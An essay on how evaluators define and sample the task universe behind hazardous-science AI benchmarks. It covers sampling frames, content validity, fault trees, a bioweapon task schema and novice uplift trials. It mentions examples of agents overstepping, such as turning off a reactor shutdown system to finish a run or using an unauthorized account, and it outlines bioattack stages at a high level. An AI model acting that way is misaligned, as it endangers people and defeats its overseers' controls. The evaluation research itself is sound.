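# Defining which risky research tasks an AI benchmark samples from

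## From a benchmark score to a claim about risky research

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or assignments, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators of hazardous science use benchmarks to find out whether an AI system could help someone carry out dangerous research, or could cause harm while doing research itself. These benchmarks contain a few hundred or a few thousand items. Someone who reads that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly usually wants to know what that implies about virology work more broadly, most of which the questions don't cover.

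Using a benchmark score to support a claim about risky research requires an inference from the test items to the research tasks themselves. That inference matters because, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*, deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance for AI agents all depend on benchmark scores. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat a score as support for an inference about some stated capability or safety property. A score of 70% can therefore support a claim about risky research only if someone has stated which set of tasks the benchmark samples from.

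### Universe, frame and sample

Statistics Canada's survey guidance, *Coverage and frames*, defines the "target population" as the units about which somebody wants information, and the "frame" as the list or other device that identifies those units and gives access to them. For a benchmark, the target population is the task universe, the full set of research activities about which the evaluators want to draw conclusions. The sampling frame is the list or classification from which they draw or write items, and the sample is the set of items that ends up in the benchmark.

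A frame has undercoverage when it omits activities that are in the universe, and overcoverage when it includes entries that are not. Misclassification causes both at once. Statistics Canada notes that this happens when a business is listed under the wrong industry, because it is then missing from the correct category and wrongly included in another.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model gives safe instructions for chemistry work in which a mistake could injure somebody. The universe contains 100 such activities, 80 in laboratories where people do the handling and 20 in automated laboratories where robots do. The evaluators use a teaching department's hazard list as their frame. It includes all 80 manual activities, none of the automated ones, and 20 classroom reactions too mild to hurt anyone.

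| Activity | Entries in the universe | Entries in the frame | Share the model handles safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual laboratory work | 80 | 80 | 90% |
| Automated laboratory work | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Harmless classroom reactions | 0 | 20 | 100% |

If the evaluators draw items at random from this list, they should expect a score of about 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92%. The figure for the universe is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. Undercoverage accounts for eight of the ten points of error and overcoverage for the other two. The eight points are the missing share of the universe multiplied by the difference in performance between the listed activities that belong to the universe and the missing ones, or 0.2 × (90 − 50). Undercoverage therefore causes no error if the model performs equally well on both groups. The evaluators cannot check this from their own data, because they have no items from the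 missing activities. They also cannot detect the gap from the length of the list, because it has 100 entries, the same number as the universe.

A sampling frame could realistically miss automated laboratories. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control equipment in robotic laboratories, argues that safety there takes far more than static, text-based chemical knowledge, since the agent has to combine chemical expertise with fine-grained perception of what is in front of it. A department writing a hazard list for students has no reason to cover this, so the list may be good for students and still make a poor sampling frame.

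Writing ten thousand questions from the same list would give 92% again, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment on a closely related fault. The researchers made AI responses that a participant had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then computed their estimates as if the sampling had been random. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between selection and outcome was only 0.029. Yet the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The experiment tested uneven selection, and undercoverage is the extreme case, in which some activities have no chance of being selected.

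### Content validity, and a museum

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models were tested, when they used a forty-question exam to judge how well a student knew a whole course. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of what would justify this inference. A test has content validity if its items are a sample of the universe the investigator is interested in, and testers ordinarily establish this by defining the universe first and then sampling systematically from it.

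They distinguished this from construct validity, which is needed when a tester wants to measure an underlying attribute, such as anxiety, that no universe of content seems adequate to define. Both ideas apply to hazardous science. A claim that a model can do most of the tasks in a defined set requires content validity. But "dangerous capability" is a construct, so a list of tasks alone can't settle whether a model has it.

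Lee Cronbach returned to the subject in 1971, asking whether a test's tasks are "truly representative of the specified universe", a question quoted in Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity*. Fitzpatrick's review found that specialists used "content validity" for at least half a dozen different things, and she recommended dropping the term. She objected that judgments about items are about the test, whereas validity concerns the interpretation of scores. She preferred "content representativeness" for the match between items and domain. In one of her examples, which applies directly to AI benchmarks, an algebra test represents linear algebra and logarithms well but leaves out trigonometry, so its total score gives less basis for a conclusion about elementary algebra as a whole.

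*Content Validity*, a modern reference entry, still defines content validity in terms of a universe, but one made up of behaviours rather than topics. The difference matters for laboratory hazards, because recalling that two substances react is a different behaviour from noticing them side by side on a bench.

In machine learning, the best-known version of the complaint is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms, which include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, follow no plan, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. The paper criticises benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability, chiefly ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language.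 ImageNet's creators took their categories almost wholesale from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that other researchers had made for another purpose. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and cut them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. Raji and colleagues call the results "samples of convenience".

They hold that no data set can measure a vague general ability, and that expanding the data set would not fix this. They recommend that benchmarks test concrete, well-scoped tasks, and suggest other methods for broader questions, including audits, adversarial testing and error analysis. They also borrow a point about averages from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or better. An average over several hazardous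 fields has the same defect, since an error rate that is tolerable in one may be disastrous in another.

How much of Raji and colleagues' criticism applies to hazardous science depends on how the evaluators describe their benchmark. A test of one named kind of accident in one kind of laboratory is close to what they recommend, while a test of "science safety" is much closer to the general benchmarks they criticize. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) faults existing science-safety benchmarks for struggling to capture risks that cross disciplines, and differences between subfields and between stages of an experiment. Its remedy is to cover more subjects, which looks a lot like making a general benchmark larger. That can still be worth doing if the evaluators have defined the full set of tasks they want to sample from, because they can then check whether a new subject fills a gap and how many subjects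 are still missing.

The idea has since become more familiar in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, similarly describes items as a sample from a larger conceptual set. But practice lags behind, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that validity has received limited attention and that documentation often doesn't state explicitly what a benchmark measures.

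### What "risky research" can mean

People use "risky research" to refer to misuse, accidents, and harmful acts that an AI agent commits without being asked. Each covers a different set of tasks, so a sampling frame built for one can be nearly useless for another.

For misuse, the universe consists of tasks with which a malicious person would want help. Which tasks these are depends on a threat model, a statement of who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. A trained chemist, for example, needs help with different things than a novice does. The universe also includes much of ordinary science, because a malicious user may ask only for innocuous components of a harmful whole, as *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the risks of AI agents in science, points out. An evaluator who lists only openly dangerous requests therefore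 leaves out part of the universe.

For a claim about accidents, the relevant tasks are those that can cause harm without anyone intending it. Tang and colleagues describe legitimate projects in which a dangerous step, product or by-product arises, as well as robots that malfunction and injure people. Many of the relevant tasks would be of little interest to an attacker, since they include the storage, cleaning and waste disposal of any working laboratory. LabSafety Bench is one test in this area. Its questions cover identifying hazards, evaluating procedures and choosing a response to an emergency, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in AI-run laboratories. *Safe-SDL* also argues that each scientific domain has a characteristic hazard profile, which is a reason not to treat a chemistry score as a score for laboratories in general.

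The remaining kind of harm comes from research agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out several steps of scientific work. An agent can cause an accident, for example by misreading a unit and overheating a flask. It can also act without permission while making no technical error, for example by ordering materials on an account it wasn't allowed to use in order to finish its assignment. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this second risk in software work as a problem of authorization rather than capability, because the agent can complete the stated task and still do damage through steps the user never approved.

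*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) samples from a universe of ordinary workspace assignments that leave an opening for harm. A catalogue of dangerous procedures would miss nearly all of them. The benchmark has 110 tasks in nine simulated workspaces. In one, an agent has to schedule meetings about an employee's departure without revealing the resignation through a shared calendar. Four model configurations were tested five times on every task, and the share of tasks that a configuration completed safely all five times ranged from 9.1% to 72.7%. The results show that current agents do overstep on harmless requests, but they don't measure how often this happens in laboratory research, which is outside the universe sampled.

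Published tests do not cover the three kinds of harm evenly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks against ten categories of risk. Its scheme separates direct misuse, unsafe execution of benign goals, goals that the agent pursues in unintended ways, and loss of human control. It sorts tool-related failures by root cause, so the same visible damage can fall in different categories. The paper finds that benchmarks test risks imposed from outside the agent disproportionately more than risks arising within it. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities named in connection with the EU's AI Act and found none that tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The two findings are consistent if tests of agents have the same gap as question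 sets, but a smaller one.

The same taxonomy includes a small check on whether a good result for one risk predicts a good result for another. The researchers compared twelve models on four benchmarks covering direct misuse, malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, and misaligned goals. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means all rankings match. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that the risks are unrelated, but the result does not support treating a misuse score as evidence about the other two.

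### The kinds of test in use

Evaluators also differ in what they make the system do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a classification for biology that works reasonably well for other fields:

- Knowledge questions, in multiple-choice or open form, show whether a model can supply facts and concepts.
- Applied tasks, which the Forum calls capability benchmarks, require the model to do a piece of work, often as an agent with tools.
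- Refusal tests present harmful requests and record whether the system, with its safeguards in place, declines them.
- Human uplift trials compare people who have the AI system with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. The difference in how well they do the task is the uplift.

The Forum adds red-team exercises, in which experts probe a system interactively, often by simulating an attack. The experts change course as they learn, so these exercises have no fixed set of items and are harder to describe in terms of sampling than the rest.

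The type of test determines both what a score means and what universe the test samples from. A high score is bad news on a test of hazardous knowledge but usually good news on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The same model can score high on both because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, evaluators often run knowledge and capability tests before the developer adds safeguards. For a refusal test, the universe consists of requests, including the setting in which they arrive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes browser agents that attempted harmful actions which the underlying model refused in an ordinary chat. For an uplift trial, the universe has to include people, with their skills, time and equipment, as well as tasks.

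Subject matter also varies under a single label. The Forum divides biological evaluations into general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and the automation of research processes. The first two consist largely of ordinary biology. A strong result in either may be a reason to investigate further, but a separate argument is needed to show how relevant it is to weapons.

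### Why no ready list exists

To survey households, a designer at Statistics Canada can start from the Address Register, the frame of the Labour Force Survey or the geographic units of the census. None of these is perfect, but the office can measure their coverage because dwellings stay in place and field staff can count them. Statistics Canada's *Frames and coverage* reports that the address frame for the 2006 census covered almost 70% of dwellings, and that the office aimed to reach between 80% and 85% by mail in 2011.

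Nobody can make the same statement about hazardous research, partly because of dual use, meaning that the same activity serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A household is either in Canada or not, but whether growing a microbe belongs in the misuse universe depends on who is growing it and why, and a list of activities records neither. Evaluators who put every dual-use technique in the frame fill it with normal science, while keeping only techniques with no peaceful use leaves out most of what a malicious person would need.

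Other entries are missing because of secrecy. People who have worked on weapons rarely publish their methods, and much of what governments know is classified. Evaluators also withhold information, for good reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's inventory of public evaluations includes blog posts and model cards that mention a test without describing it in depth, so outsiders cannot always tell which activities earlier evaluators chose.

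Fitzpatrick notes that designers of employment tests choose content based on job analyses and the judgments of people who know the job. A designer can watch electricians for a month and write down what they do. This works well for employment tests, but deliberate attacks using advanced science are too rare to provide a comparable record, and the successful attempts may differ from the failures in ways no one has documented. Accidents are more common, but most past accidents happened in laboratories staffed by people, so we can learn little from them about what goes wrong when an AI agent is in charge.

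The universe of risky research tasks also keeps changing. Tang and colleagues included a category for emerging technologies, such as advanced nanomaterials and quantum computing, alongside chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational risks. A hazard list written before robotic laboratories existed could have been complete then but would now have the gap shown in the example above. The Forum expects developers to need types of evaluation that fit none of its current categories.

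When a population has no good register, Statistics Canada advises survey designers to combine several incomplete sampling frames or to reach the units indirectly through something they can list. It also advises them to report known gaps between what users need and what the survey covers. For hazardous research, evaluators can list, for example, regulated substances, fields of science and the opinions of specialists. They can also start from a threat model and work out which tasks the harm would require.

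## Breaking a threat scenario into tasks

To decompose a threat scenario, evaluators start from a harm and work back to the tasks that a person or machine would have to carry out for it to happen. They can use the list of tasks as a sampling frame and write benchmark items for each one. Each task has a stated connection to a harm, unlike the entries in a list of chemicals or scientific fields. The list can also record how the tasks depend on one another, information that is lost when evaluators average the answers into one score.

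### An overheated reaction, worked through

Suppose evaluators want to test AI agents that run automated chemistry laboratories, and they choose an overheated reaction as the accident. They first specify the actor, the objective, the hazard and the route to harm. The actor is an AI agent that controls the equipment overnight. Its objective, making a batch of an ordinary compound, is legitimate. The hazard is heat, and the route to harm is a closed vessel that gets hot enough to burst. Each choice changes the list of tasks. For instance, if the actor were a student standing at the bench, the list would need a task about wearing a face shield.

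The evaluators then list the stages of the work, which here are planning, setup, heating and emergency response, and split each stage into tasks. Planning includes converting the units in a published procedure and working out how much heat a larger batch gives off. During setup, the agent enters a target temperature and the limit at which a separate safety system shuts the reaction down. While the mixture heats, the agent compares the readings with the expected values, and in an emergency it responds to the alarm and alerts a person. The evaluators can stop splitting a task once it is small enough for them to write an item about it and say what a correct response would be.

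Next, the evaluators mark what is necessary and what merely helps. In an accident scenario this means asking which failures have to occur before anyone gets hurt. The shutdown system has to fail, because otherwise it would cool the vessel in time. An untidy log file makes mistakes harder to spot, but the vessel can burst without one. The evaluators also mark alternatives, since the mixture could get too hot for several unrelated reasons. Safety engineers draw the result as a fault tree, in which "and" joins events that must all happen and "or" joins events of which one is enough:

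- The vessel bursts if all three of these things happen ("and"):
  - The mixture gets too hot, for at least one of these reasons ("or"):
    - The agent misreads a unit and sets the target too high.
    - The agent copies the target from a different reaction.
    - The agent enlarges the batch without allowing for the extra heat.
    - The temperature probe reads too low.
  - The shutdown system does not work, for at least one of these reasons ("or"):
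    - The agent has set its limit too high.
    - The agent has turned it off in order to finish the run.
    - The system has a fault.
  - Nobody steps in, for at least one of these reasons ("or"):
    - The agent dismisses the alarm.
    - The building is empty.

The tree has nine endpoints, or leaves, but there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to burst the vessel with one leaf from each branch. A benchmark with nine items, one for each leaf, would test none of those combinations.

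Six of the leaves are actions the agent takes, which evaluators can turn directly into items. The bad probe, the faulty shutdown system and the empty building are conditions that evaluators can build into an item, for example by giving the agent a probe that reads low and watching whether it notices. Turning off the shutdown system to finish the run is a harmful act that nobody requested, and a multiple-choice question about safe temperatures wouldn't show whether an agent would do it.

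The tree can also be used to calculate the probability of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mixture gets too hot in 2% of runs, the shutdown system fails 5% of the time, and nobody steps in half the time. If these events are independent, the vessel bursts in 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05% of runs, or one in 2,000. But suppose half of the overheating comes from misread units, and the agent uses the same misread unit to set the shutdown limit. The shutdown system then fails every time the agent makes this mistake, and the probability of a burst rises to 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, which is about 0.53%, or one run in 190. The shared mistake makes the accident roughly ten times as likely, and separate tests of the two settings would not show this increase.

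A tree for deliberate misuse has the same form, except that its leaves are things an attacker has to get right.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) breaks down deliberate attacks with bacteria. Its Bacterial Biothreat Schema has nine categories of activity, which divide into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. The tasks are linked to 1,361 queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while trying to complete a task. One published example is "Which WMD have historically been favored by terrorist groups?" Later papers in the series turn the queries into prompts for AI models.

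The research team drafted a first version from earlier literature and gave it to ten biosecurity experts, mainly asking what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the White House science office and a university institute of microbiology. The experts then listed tasks for each element, starting with the elements they knew best and the tasks they considered most important. The team combined the answers and removed duplicates, which left 117 tasks.

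Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical background in biology, and they were meant to ask what an untrained attacker might ask. Each task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert. If the ten experts had said that AI could help extensively with a task, it went to five writers, including at least two experts. The writers produced 2,991 queries, or about 26 per task.

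The researchers then cut this list by more than half. They removed questions that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, and they merged questions that asked the same thing. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for possible use in other benchmarks. Some entries were so specific that they read like finished prompts, so the researchers saved them for the prompt-writing stage.

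| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
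| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |

The last column matters if someone averages over all the queries. A task in agent determination (choosing the bacterium) has more than twice as many queries as a task in operational security, so it would get that much more weight in the average. The paper gives no reason to weight it more heavily. Evaluators can avoid the unequal weighting by averaging within each task first, which the hierarchy allows.

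The experts also labelled each task in four ways:

- Necessity: the task is either essential to an attack or "preferred but not necessary".
- Context: the task applies to every attack, or only to certain bacteria, objectives or pathways.
- Type: the task is technical, operational or a mixture of both.
- AI potential: the expert's own estimate of how much a language model could help, from none to extensive.

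These labels partly show which tasks are joined by "and" and which by "or". An essential task is one that every attack requires, while a pathway-dependent task matters only to an attacker who has chosen a particular pathway. The schema lists seven pathways for obtaining a starting sample, including already having it, and an attacker needs only one of these pathways. The labels don't form a full tree, though, because they don't specify which combinations of tasks would be enough for an attack.

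The 117 tasks also include nothing about the actor, which is odd, because Ackerman and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for ignoring differences between actors, such as a state weapons programme and a small group of extremists. They addressed this by having both experts and non-experts write queries. This probably widens the range of questions, but an evaluator still can't tell which tasks a given actor would need help with.

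### What the inclusion rules leave out

The experts were told to list only tasks that are specific to biological threats. Choosing a drone that suits a biological agent qualifies, but buying a drone does not, because people planning other kinds of attack might buy one too. One reason for the rule was that if many items depend on the same general skill, a model that improves at that skill will appear to have improved at many different things.

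The rule excludes general work, such as raising money or communicating in secret, which an attacker may need just as much as the biology. This conflicts with the paper's own criticism that earlier benchmarks neglect the non-biological parts of an attack. The researchers report that in their previous experiments, which they can't describe for security reasons, AI models sometimes gave a large amount of operational help, some of which the frame now excludes. The experts do not seem to have applied the rule strictly, since one of the few published tasks is marked as mostly generic. A score from this frame can therefore support a claim about the specifically biological parts of an attack, but a claim about whole attacks would need a second benchmark for the general parts.

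The experts also had to choose tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years. This keeps the frame from going out of date with every new product, and it still allows for changing methods, since "obtain a sample" will be a task in five years even if people do it differently. But the rule discourages experts from listing tasks that exist only because of a recent technology, such as supervising a robotic laboratory, and these may be the tasks that AI changes most. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks do not yet account for language models connected to autonomous laboratories or to AI tools for designing proteins and viral vectors. If a new technology changes a pathway, they propose revising only the tasks and elements it affects.

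Outsiders can't check most of this breakdown, because only vetted users can see the ordered list of tasks, which could serve as a blueprint, and the public outline lists only 16 of the 27 elements, those in the first five categories. That seems reasonable, but readers have to trust the experts on whether the remaining 11 elements are complete.

### Five stages, two scenarios and a word

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) uses a much coarser division, with five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each stage has one research task, written by specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Fifty biology experts and fifty students attempted all five tasks in writing, half of each group with the internet alone and half with GPT-4 as well. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10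 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Judging by the names, OpenAI's ideation stage covers three categories of the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, which together contain 30 tasks. OpenAI has no separate stage for attack enhancement or operational security, which together account for 18 of the schema's tasks. One task can hardly represent a whole stage, and OpenAI says it can't be sure its questions captured all aspects of each task type. But the coarse division made it possible to test people. Participants took 20 to 30 minutes per task, so at the same pace each person would need between 39 and 59 hours to complete all 117 of the schema's tasks.

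*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides events into steps to show where governments could intervene. It follows a malicious actor and a legitimate scientist whose laboratory has an accident. Both start with an idea, gather information, obtain materials and handle them. The malicious actor also has to make a weapon and release it deliberately, while the scientist's accident is a failure of containment. Batalis notes that much of the information would be useful to either person.

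The same benchmark item can belong to two task universes, and the same answer can lower the risk in one while raising it in the other. For example, a model that explains a laboratory procedure clearly, with all the precautions, may make an accident less likely but misuse easier.

Batalis draws both scenarios as a line of steps for simplicity, but warns that in real life the steps can repeat, go backwards or occur in a different order. Ackerman and colleagues chose the word "schema" for the same reason. They say that "biothreat chain" is the more common term but implies a linear process, whereas their reviewers' comments made clear that an attack could involve feedback loops and alternative pathways. The choice of word affects how people interpret results, because "chain" implies that a model that can't help with one step can't help with the whole attack, even though the attacker may be able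 to go around that step if there are alternatives.

### Why an average over tasks can mislead

Suppose a harm requires ten steps, and a person using an AI model succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the person completes all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of attempts. If the person instead always succeeds at nine steps and always fails at the other, the average success rate per step is still 90%, but no attempt succeeds. For independent steps with an average success rate of 90%, the completion rate can't exceed about 35%, because the product of the success rates is largest when they are all equal.

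If failures at different steps are not independent, the same average success rate per step allows an even wider range of completion rates. Suppose again that each of ten steps fails in 10% of attempts, so the average success rate per step is 90%. If all the steps fail in the same attempts, the person finishes 90% of the time. If exactly one step fails in every attempt, and which step fails varies between attempts, the person never finishes.

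Alternative methods cause the opposite error. If there are four ways to do something and a model can help with only one, its average score is 25%, but an attacker who finds that one way has all the help they need. Ackerman and colleagues make a similar point about a model that answers only 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Those answers might together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task, in which case the low score understates the risk.

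They also compare two models on 100 questions split into ten equal groups. One model answers four questions in every group and scores 40. The other answers every question in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. Each group in their example measures a different aspect of risk, but the groups could also represent steps. If all ten steps were required, the higher-scoring model would be no help with half of them. If the groups were ten alternative routes, that model could answer every question about five routes, while the other could answer only 40% of the questions about any route.

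Scoring rules can deal with part of this problem. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This rule accounts for dependencies within a task but not between the five stages, because each task involved a different process and biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

### Steps and sequences in a real laboratory

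*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that provides a rough check on this reasoning. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the developers' safety classifiers. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus.

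Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports the success rates for the separate tasks in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The averages and products below are calculated from those rates.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
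| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Average of the three | 34% | 28% |
| Product of the three | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The average of the task success rates is about six times the true completion rate in the AI group, and it puts that group ahead even though slightly fewer of its members finished. The product of the rates is too low because the tasks were not independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Active Site describes the chance of completing everything as the product of the chances for each task, but multiplying the overall success rates is correct only for independent tasks. Even allowing for the cell culture rule, one would expect about four people in the whole trial to finish, and nine did. The most likely explanation is that the same capable people tended to succeed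 at several tasks, though with numbers this small some of the difference could be luck.

The trial gives only weak evidence about how much the AI models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

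The researchers' estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is much lower than the figure from compounding the 1.42 gain over three required tasks, which is 1.42³, or about 2.9. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, but these comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A benchmark built from those steps would have suggested a consistent AI advantage that the completion rates did not show.

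The trial also showed how hard it is to guess which step will stop people. Based on pilot work, the team had assumed that 58.5% of participants without AI and 85.5% of those with it would succeed at molecular cloning, but only 18% and 16% did. The team had also expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it turned out to be much easier. When experts label tasks by difficulty, or by how much AI could help, evaluators should treat the labels as guesses until somebody has tried the tasks.

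Even the 5.2% and 6.6% aren't rates for a complete project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and for safety they designed the tasks so that the product of one did not feed into the next. OpenAI separated its five tasks for a similar reason. Connecting the steps is itself a task, and neither study tested it. It includes, for instance, noticing that a flawed result from one stage will ruin the next. This task is easy to leave out of a frame because it doesn't belong to any one stage.

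According to a post by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to o3, but it gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. The trial's results are also getting old, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with no laboratory work.

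If a repeat of the trial did find a large gain, the overall risk would probably rise by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in such a trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is an opinion, but it makes sense if an outbreak also depends on things the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and wanting to cause one.

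### Designers are not attackers

The main objection to breaking a misuse scenario into tasks is that the people doing so have never carried out such an attack. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on their team or among their participants has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to rely on past cases and deduction. They cite an argument by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that evaluators must be at least as good as attackers at finding harmful uses of a system. An attacker may also be more motivated than an evaluator to find a route that nobody has thought of.

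They reply that their experts have assessed real threats for governments or studied historical cases, and so probably know more about developing biological weapons than most attackers do. They also planned a role-playing exercise in which people with different levels of skill act as attackers, partly to find prompts that the other methods miss. But they concede that the weakness may remain, and conclude that evaluators should combine benchmarks with red-teaming because benchmarks alone are not enough.

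I find the reply convincing for known routes but much less so for new ones. An expert who knows the history of weapons programmes is likely to notice if a list omits a step that every past programme had to take. That knowledge is less useful for spotting a shortcut that no past programme took, and an attacker needs only one.

If the experts leave a required step out of the tree, the attack looks easier than it is, and evaluators will overestimate the risk. Missing an alternative route is more dangerous, because the attack then looks harder than it is, and evaluators may be reassured by a model that fails on every route they listed. The objection is mostly about this second kind of omission. In the overheated reaction example, the equivalent would be missing a fifth way for the mixture to get too hot, but there the evaluators could at least run the equipment with harmless materials and see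 what goes wrong.

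## Asking experts and estimating what they missed

Experts may leave a task off a list because they don't think of it, because a senior colleague seems to disagree and they keep quiet, or because they assume the question doesn't cover it. Evaluators can prevent some of these omissions by changing how they ask. They can also estimate how many tasks are still missing after everyone has answered, using a method biologists developed for counting animals.

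### Ways of asking

The simplest precaution is to have the experts write their lists alone before any discussion. In a meeting, the first few suggestions influence what everyone else brings up. If somebody starts with buying equipment, the discussion will probably stay on purchasing for a while, and a person who was thinking about waste disposal may forget to mention it. Separate lists also show who named which task, which evaluators need to know to estimate how many tasks nobody named.

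The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, adds rounds of anonymous feedback. A coordinator collects written answers, sends everyone a summary without names, and asks them to revise. The experts don't know whether an odd suggestion came from a professor or a technician, so the method mainly prevents omissions caused by deference. But Delphi studies often aim for agreement, and a coordinator who keeps only entries with majority support will delete the tasks that only one expert knew about. When the goal is a complete list, it's better to keep every entry until the last round and record how many experts support it.

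In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, see each other's anonymous answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then answer again in private. The discussion is meant to catch omissions that come from reading the question differently. A chemist who takes "laboratory accident" to mean an injury at the bench will leave out robotic laboratories, and may discover this only by talking to someone who included them. Researchers designed IDEA for numerical estimates, which they can average, so evaluators using it for task lists would instead have to keep every task that appears on any of the final lists.

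These methods do little about a task that nobody on the panel thinks of. Industrial safety teams use guide words for that. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the design of a plant section by section and combines each property of the process, such as temperature or flow, with a fixed set of words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "other than". For each combination, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. Here is how this might look for the overheated reaction in an automated laboratory:

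| Guide word | Applied to | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| More | Temperature | What could make the mixture hotter than planned? |
| Less | Stirring | What if the stirrer slows down and heat builds up in one spot? |
| As well as | Contents of the vessel | What if residue from the last batch reacts too? |
| No | Response to the alarm | What if nobody answers it? |
| Other than | The agent's instructions | What if the agent does something nobody asked for? |

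The fault tree for that accident listed four causes of overheating, but not poor stirring or residue. Any chemist on the team would know that residue can react, and the guide word just prompts them to think of it.

The last row goes beyond normal HAZOP practice, in which teams apply the words to physical properties. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about what causes accidents that are no longer complete, partly because of the use of computers. A team that considered only temperatures and flows would have no prompt to consider an agent that turns off the shutdown system to finish its run.

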